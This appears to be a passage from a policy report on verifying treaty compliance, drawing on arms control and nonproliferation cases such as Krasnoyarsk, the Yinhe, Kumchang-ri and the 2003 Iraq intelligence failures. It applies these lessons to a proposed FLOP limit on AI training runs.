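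The Board has used its discretion both to find noncompliance and to withhold that finding. In 1993 it reported North Korea to the UN for noncompliance and for the agency's inability to verify, as the title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records. It considered failures by South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005–8) to declare nuclear material or activities very serious, but did not find noncompliance. Carlson points to weak regulation and insufficient training in both countries. That may well justify the decisions, but it also means that two states with similar undeclared material can receive different findings depending on how well they explain themselves.

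### Standards of proof

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, has never adopted one standard of proof for all cases. Bills, in a Lund University thesis, writes that the court requires "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations but is more flexible in other cases.

The case most like covert cheating is *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not show directly that Albania knew of the minefield. The International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew merely because it controlled the area. But because this control kept Britain from obtaining direct proof, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely,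 and experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, although it did not establish who laid the mines.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf, which the United States claimed were self-defence. One attack followed the mining of an American warship. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, evidence that the International Court of Justice called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Since the United States was claiming the right to use force, it had to prove that Iran was responsible, and the court found that it had not done so.

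In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity (*Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2007). It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. In November 2026, the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. According to *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, the court kept the "fully conclusive" standard and inferred the intent to destroy the group from circumstantial evidence. The judges split nine to six, and Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that the dissenters questioned whether the evidence of intent met the required standard.

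None of these standards is numerical. The court requires more proof when the charge is more serious, whereas a government's threshold for acting falls as the suspected violation becomes more serious. A government that fears a catastrophic violation may decide to act at a probability of 10%, knowing that a court would want something close to certainty. A finding that the evidence was insufficient, as in *Oil Platforms*, does not establish that the accused state was innocent.

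The compliance reports that the US executive branch sends to Congress are less strict than a court and use graded language. In the 1980s they distinguished outright violations from "probable", "likely" and "potential" ones. These words usefully preserve some of the uncertainty, but they can combine two different doubts. The government may be unsure what the other side did, or it may know what happened but be unsure whether the treaty forbids it. More satellite photographs might resolve the first doubt but would not resolve the second.

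### Militarily significant violations

A violation can be certain in law and still make little difference to anyone's security. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, took this into account when he defined effective verification in 1988, while the Senate was considering a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles. He argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to change the military balance if it goes unanswered.

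By this standard, monitors may miss small violations as long as they catch big ones in time for the victim to respond. How large a violation must be to matter depends partly on the victim's preparations, since a country that can respond in a month can tolerate larger violations than a country that needs three years. Critics could reply that a state that gets away with small violations will try larger ones. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker addressed this concern by adding that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even when they posed no immediate risk.

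### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one was far inside the Soviet Union and looked out across Soviet territory. A radar deep in the interior could help guide interceptors in a nationwide defense, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

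Its location was therefore clear, but its purpose was disputed. The treaty exempted large radars that tracked objects in space, and Moscow claimed that this was one. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in early 1984 and dropped the qualification a year later. Arms Control Wonk (2019) recounts that prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, agreed that it broke the treaty. By December 1986 a Soviet official had admitted the violation in an internal note, while Soviet diplomats continued to tell the Americans that the station was for monitoring space.

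The radar's military value was much less clear. If it was a battle-management radar, for directing interceptors, it could have been an early step towards a nationwide defence. Large radars take years to build, so a state that finished them in advance could later deploy the interceptors more quickly. If it was only an early-warning radar in the wrong place, it gave Moscow a capability that the treaty would have allowed at the border. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State Baker in September 1989 that it was an early-warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. Because this was the less damaging explanation, his word alone is not enough to establish the radar's purpose. But satellites could watch this single unfinished radar for years, which left plenty of time to respond. On Nitze's test, it would have been significant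 mainly as part of something larger.

The United States nevertheless treated the legal breach as important in itself. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, it said new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone. It also threatened to declare the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States grounds to end the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Moscow offered compromises, including giving the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but Washington insisted on demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face". The Soviet side made accusations too, and a Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, answered the American charge by pointing to a new American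 radar in Greenland.

On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze publicly conceded that the radar was "a clear violation", and by the following May the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The United States never carried out its threat to declare a material breach. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and giving up the radar removed an obstacle to it. The admission came six years after the radar was discovered, even though Shevardnadze himself compared the building's size to that of a pyramid.

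### A limit in FLOP

A numerical cap on AI training would avoid the argument over purpose. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be a violation whatever the model is for, and so would a run of 10^26 FLOP, about ninety times larger. Both would violate what is probably the treaty's most essential provision, so on a strict reading of Article 60 both could be material breaches, although a 10% excess is unlikely to change the balance of power.

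Measurement uncertainty would make it even harder to tell whether a run exceeded the limit. An outsider might estimate a run's size by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity in use. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10^24 assuming 40% use, it falls to 0.6 × 10^24 at 20% and rises to 1.8 × 10^24 at 60%, so the accused state could be well within the limit or well over it. A much larger run would be a violation under any of these assumptions.

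Existing agreements offer precedents for treating small excesses differently from large ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of their 150-kiloton test limit a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. IAEA safeguards aim at the timely detection of diverted nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb after allowing for production losses. An AI agreement could likewise require an explanation for any run above 10^24 FLOP, but define a material breach as a run above some higher figure or a pattern of smaller excesses.

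The higher figure would be difficult to choose. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of capacity, could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, so a violation that was minor when analysts first noticed it might be sixty times the limit by the time governments agreed on what they had seen. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same FLOP, so the figure would become too high unless the parties kept lowering it. A state that knew the higher figure might also treat it as the real limit.

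## How can a suspicion be cleared up without force?

A government that suspects a violation can ask the accused state for an explanation and, if the answer does not satisfy it, ask to inspect the site. If the state is innocent, either request does far less harm than an air strike. But a cheating state can delay its answers and dispute access to each room while it finishes the work or removes the evidence. Treaties therefore set deadlines for most steps and rules on who can demand or block an inspection.

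### Asking for an explanation

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, contains some of the most detailed rules for clearing up suspicions. The convention took effect in 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A party that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification directly from that state, which must answer within 10 days.

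The worried state can also take its question to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the accused state again has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the worried state can ask for more, and the Council may have experts examine the available information. The worried state can then request a special session of the Council. If it still has doubts 60 days after first going to the Council, it can request a special session of all the parties, which a third of them must support. Both bodies can recommend measures to resolve the matter.

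A reply that meets these deadlines may still be untrue. In October 2021, 45 states gave Russia 10 days to answer questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia responded with its own request for clarification, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Assessment of the Responses of France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom*.

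Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European states accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin derived from a poisonous frog, and Russia "categorically rejected" the charge (Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026)). On 5 March, the five states asked the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain clarification. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, and France sent a further letter in May (the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026)). Russia's representative argued that toxins belong only under the Biological Weapons Convention (Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*), but the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cited the OPCW director-general's confirmation that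 the Chemical Weapons Convention covers epibatidine.

### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one party can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a suspected site anywhere under another party's jurisdiction or control, whether or not that party has declared the site. The director-general must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its point of entry. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

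After the team arrives at the airport, the convention's Verification Annex gives the accused state up to 108 hours to let the team inside the requested perimeter. With the 12 hours' notice, the state could have five days to clean up. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, which makes it harder to drive evidence away unnoticed.

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has come to light since. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained in February 2026 that OPCW members had not begun a formal investigation of Russia. In November the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called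 on the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, but did not ask for a challenge inspection.

A government has several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must provide the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim vindication even if it moved the evidence in time. The convention's Executive Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection and can consider making it pay for the inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection.

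Governments have more often invited the OPCW to investigate on their own territory. Ukraine collected samples from a trench that it said a Russian drone had hit with a tear gas grenade, and OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in the samples, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The tests identified the substance without requiring access to Russia, but they did not show who had dropped the grenade. Russia denies using illegal munitions.

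The inspectorate may also struggle to meet its deadlines. By May 2025, 51 states had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December because members had not paid about a quarter of the budget (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)).

### Managed access

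A state that makes no chemical weapons may still have missiles or codes it wants to hide from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets it protect secrets unrelated to the treaty through managed access, letting inspectors in under conditions that limit what they can learn. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict sample analysis to whether chemicals relevant to the treaty are present. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

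Inspectors can also agree to enter only some rooms, if they choose which ones. Suppose a missile factory has 100 rooms, and five contain a banned workshop that inspectors would recognise on sight. If they pick 10 rooms at random, they have about a 42% chance of entering at least one of the five. If they pick 30, the chance rises to about 84%, although 70 rooms stay closed.

### Rules in other treaties

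The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a stricter voting rule for inspections. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an on-site inspection, so the accused state's friends could block one by abstaining. The deadlines are short because some of the evidence disappears. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground nuclear explosion, loses half its activity about every five days. A state would have 48 hours to answer a request for clarification, the Council would have to vote within 96 hours of an inspection request, and the team would have to arrive within six days of that request. However, the treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

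The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Article V commits the parties to consult each other about problems, and they later agreed to hold a formal consultative meeting within 60 days of a party's request. Cuba requested one in 1997 after accusing the United States of spraying crop-eating insects over the island, and the meeting reached no definite conclusion. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia used both articles in 2022.

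IAEA inspectors have two ways to look beyond a state's declared nuclear material. In a state that has accepted the Additional Protocol, they can use complementary access to check a suspicious inconsistency, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they may need only two hours' notice to see another building there. The standard safeguards agreement also provides for special inspections when the agency lacks the information it needs to do its job. The state has to agree before inspectors can visit additional locations, and there is no fixed deadline. If it refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent, which obliges the state to grant it without delay.

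The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set deadlines for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit one, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

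Critics of the deal objected that Iran could clean up a site in those 24 days. Uranium is hard to remove completely. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. The critics had a stronger case about computer simulations of a weapon and explosives tests without nuclear material, which leave no uranium to find. A draft AI agreement contains a 24-hour inspection rule.

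### Why an innocent state may refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections intrusive enough to prove compliance may also help an enemy. An inspector looking for a banned weapon in an army base also sees the base's defences.

In their model, one state monitors another that could arm in secret. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to make it unattractive, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the monitored state will comply if:

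[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for compliance, which the state loses if monitors catch it or if its new weapon appears. *G* is the gain from being armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. To deter an effort, monitors have to detect at least 44% of unfinished ones. If the monitored state can safely accept inspections that detect up to 60%, a deal is possible. If inspections that detect more than 30% would reveal enough to invite an attack, no deal can satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with one.

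Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections, almost always at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces or the facilities of the Special Security Office. That office had worked to hide the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

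A state may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal how small its military stocks were. Its ministers feared that if France learned of the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

Better inspection methods can make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s, during talks on banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The eventual treaty allowed more limited inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. An international inspectorate could likewise report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted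 it to keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq made such trust harder to justify.

The model assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. It can therefore explain why an honest state would refuse an inspection, but not why a government might accuse an honest state because of a wrong seismic formula.

### What a refusal proves

How much a refusal proves depends on what the inspectors asked for. If they demand unrestricted access, many innocent states would refuse too, so a refusal adds little to the suspicion. If they offer managed access, perhaps only 10% of innocent states would refuse. If 90% of cheating states still did, a refusal would raise a 5% probability of cheating to 32%. If cheating states were only twice as likely as innocent ones to refuse, it would raise that probability to about 10%. An accuser therefore learns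 more from a refusal if it has offered reasonable protection for secrets.

But managed access makes a clean inspection less conclusive. If the probability of cheating is 30% beforehand, a clean result from an inspection that would catch 90% of violations lowers it to about 4%. If restrictions mean the inspection would catch only 60%, a clean result lowers the probability from 30% to about 15%.

### The Yinhe, 1993

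In July 1993 American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled in an interview that his colleagues thought the information "solid gold" (van Heijst, *Spy vs Spy*, 2018). The CIA feared that China would remove the evidence if warned, so American diplomats delayed their formal protest until the ship had left Chinese ports. China denied that the chemicals were on board.

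The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the United States could not demand an inspection under it. In Tkacik's account, customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the Yinhe's manifest, but other containers were packed so tightly around it that nobody could open it. American warships and aircraft tracked the ship, and Washington pressed Middle Eastern countries not to let it dock, which kept it at sea for 24 days. China eventually agreed to a joint search at the Saudi port of Dammam. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and the State Department admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers had "revealed no evidence" of the chemicals (Los Angeles Times, *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*).

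The search established what was on the ship at Dammam, but not what had been on it in July. Some American officials privately maintained that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. The Chinese shipping line called this "absolutely impossible" and claimed $12.93 million in damages (South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*). Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, said his sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list, but that customs officials stopped them after Beijing intercepted an American agent's report (Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*).

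Hua's account is second-hand, and Tkacik never found out whether the intelligence was wrong or China had set a trap. If Hua was right, the Americans were correct about the planned shipment but did not know that China had cancelled it. A private warning before the ship sailed could have kept the chemicals from Iran without a confrontation, though Washington would have had no proof. Instead there was a confrontation, and according to Tkacik, China cited the Yinhe from then on when it dismissed American intelligence claims.

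### North Korea refuses, 1993

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a longer period, so North Korea could have had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent nuclear waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared and seemed to have disguised. Waste from these sites could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made.

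In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested special inspections of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's Board examined the satellite photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

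An innocent government could have given the same reason for refusing, especially since the agency was relying on photographs from North Korea's main enemy. But the case against North Korea rested on more than its refusal, because the samples had already contradicted its declaration. The refusal mainly prevented the agency from finding out how much plutonium was missing. Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea could keep the waste sites closed to inspectors until much of the work on two new power reactors was complete. The reactors never reached that stage, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

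### Kumchang-ri, 1998–99

In August 1998 the American press reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, and that intelligence officials suspected it was a secret nuclear facility, which could have violated the 1994 deal. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy. He pointed out that North Korea put many kinds of facilities underground, and urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

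North Korea first demanded $300 million for access to the underground site at Geumchang-ri. After months of talks, it settled for a pilot potato-growing project, alongside large food donations that the US government insisted were purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* puts the food delivered after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, and describes it as a replacement for the cash.

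A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They found a large, empty tunnel complex, most of it still bare rock. The State Department's spokesman cautioned that construction had not reached the stage where nuclear equipment would be expected (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999)), so the emptiness alone proved little. The layout was better evidence, because the US government concluded that the underground area was the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second team found the site unchanged a year later (Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000)). Critics replied that North Korea could still convert it.

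These visits cleared one complex, but North Korea had invited the inspectors as an exception, so they gained no right to see other sites. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere.

### Settling a dispute or delaying it

The Kumchang-ri visit resolved the immediate suspicion even though it came nine months after the first reports, because North Korea could not have filled in a reactor hall without leaving signs. The delay did little harm, since the site was far from finished. If someone had removed the chemicals from the Yinhe, it would have looked like any other cargo ship, so a search weeks later could not show whether the original report was true.

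The accused state also needs a reason to cooperate. At Kumchang-ri, North Korea could get food in return for showing the Americans empty tunnels. In 1993, letting inspectors into its waste sites risked exposing its false declaration. The IAEA's Board could demand access but not enforce it, and China, which had a veto in the Security Council, opposed sanctions. A procedure with short deadlines would have produced a refusal sooner, which might have been useful, but it would not have got inspectors into the sites.

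The tolerable delay depends on what the accused state can do in the meantime. In the 24 days that the Iran deal allowed, the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could do about eight times the computation that the draft by Scher and colleagues permits for a training run. One remedy is to stop the suspected activity while the dispute continues. The 1994 deal left open the question of North Korea's past plutonium production, but it shut down the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring, and North Korea made no more plutonium there for the next eight years.

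## Why was the case against Iraq wrong in 2003?

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after accusing Saddam Hussein's government of hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. But Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme in the early 1990s. American intelligence agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq once before, when they underestimated its weapons programmes.

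### The programme that everyone missed

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies estimated that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no organised programme. IAEA inspectors had regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been secretly pursuing several methods of enriching uranium. The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

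Under the 1991 ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles before the UN Security Council would lift economic sanctions. It declared some of what it had and hid the rest. The inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected, so in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq destroyed them without inspectors present and kept few records, which later made it very hard to prove that the weapons were gone.

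Kamil defected in August 1995, and Iraq then released a large cache of documents. It admitted that it had produced 30,165 litres of biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War. American agencies had thought it might have made up to 1,000. Iraq's account was now closer to the truth, but the admissions confirmed that it had been lying for four years. Inspectors left in 1998 after Iraq stopped cooperating. At the end of 2000, American agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme, but analysts who had underestimated Iraq before were afraid of doing so again.

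### The October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the American agencies' joint estimates, completed one on Iraq after about three weeks' work. In its *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They had high confidence in the first claim and moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes.

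After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials and scientists. It reported in 2004.

| What the agencies claimed in 2002 | Main evidence | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Purchases of aluminium tubes | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and probably wanted the tubes for rockets |
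| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them | Curveball, an Iraqi asylum seeker | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92, and there was no evidence of mobile plants |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and was making more | Gaps in its accounts and satellite photographs of trucks | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and did not resume production |

The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, but the chemical munitions it recovered all dated from before the 1991 war.

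### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed.

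The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges. The Department of Energy calculated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Yet the Army's experts on conventional weapons called the rocket explanation "highly unlikely", although their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

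Every agency agreed that the aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy could work in a centrifuge. This was weak evidence of Iraq's purpose, because a state that wanted only rockets would have bought much the same tubes. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called that a probable cover story. Analysts who took either an admission or a denial as support for their theory could not learn from Iraq's answers that it was wrong.

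The rocket explanation did not fully account for why Iraq asked for more precise tubes than its rockets had used before, or why, shortly before the war, it accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group attributed these decisions mainly to inefficiency and fear. Engineers had tightened the specifications to satisfy a demanding boss, without working out why their rockets were inaccurate.

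### Curveball

The agencies based their judgement on biological weapons almost entirely on the claims of an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims, including that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. German intelligence officers questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check his background, arguing that it was only passing on his information. In the October estimate, the agencies called him "credible", apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible.

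Three other sources appeared to corroborate Curveball, with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again two months later. Another retracted his story after the war. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile plants used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite photographs.

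A CIA division chief told the WMD Commission that a German official had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. That December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and accurate, and her view prevailed. The division chief said he repeated the warning to the CIA's deputy director shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and raised it with the director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. The deputy director did not remember any such warning, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. Nobody told Powell about the doubts, and he presented Curveball's claims about mobile plants to the Council.

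After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been abroad in 1998, the year he said he saw a fatal accident at a germ weapons site. Two captured trailers that looked like the mobile plants he had described were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA did not question him until March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

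### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to ask about it. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no such contract, but recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He said he had taken this to mean uranium and had let the matter drop.

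In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what appeared to be documents from a deal for Iraq to buy African uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned other agencies that they might be fake, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months and kept reporting the claim. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq recently sought uranium from Africa. When the IAEA received the documents, it quickly identified them as forgeries. Among other errors, they referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

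The CIA withdrew the original reports in April 2003 after concluding that they were based on the same forgeries. Britain's official review, led by Robin Butler, nevertheless defended the British claim in 2004 because the government had other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It also found a record of an Iraqi embassy turning down an offer of uranium in 2001.

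The Niger papers mattered less to the October estimate than the tubes did. The agencies left reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa out of their key judgements, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called them "highly dubious". But the Department of Energy, which had correctly rejected the centrifuge theory, still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and cited those reports as one reason.

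### The missing chemical weapons

UN inspectors compared the weapons Iraq had produced with those it could show it had used or destroyed. In July 1998 they found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than the inspectors had believed, which left more weapons unaccounted for. But there were few records of the weapons Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991, so there would have been a gap whether Iraq had kept the missing weapons or destroyed them.

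The agencies based their figure of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents largely on such gaps and on how much Iraq could have produced. They based their claim that Iraq had resumed production mainly on 2002 satellite photographs of a type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that so many shipments meant the army already had them, and that Iraq must therefore have made more. If each inference had an 80% chance of being right given that the previous ones were, the chance that all three were right was only about 51%.

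After the war, American imagery analysts reexamined one of the most suspicious depots and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance. Activity may also have appeared to increase partly because the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites during 2001 and 2002. The weapons analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown.

Curveball's stories also affected this judgement. One chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until the reports of hidden germ plants made them lean the other way.

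### Resolution 1441

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had to submit a full declaration of its weapons programmes and cooperate with inspectors. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Iraq could therefore commit a further breach without anyone finding a weapon, as with the IAEA rule for cases where inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place.

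"Material breach" had a different role here from its role in treaty law, where it lets other parties suspend or end an agreement. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The American and British governments argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authorisation, so a material breach of its terms could revive it. Their opponents replied that the ceasefire was the Council's own, and that individual states could not end it without a new Council decision.

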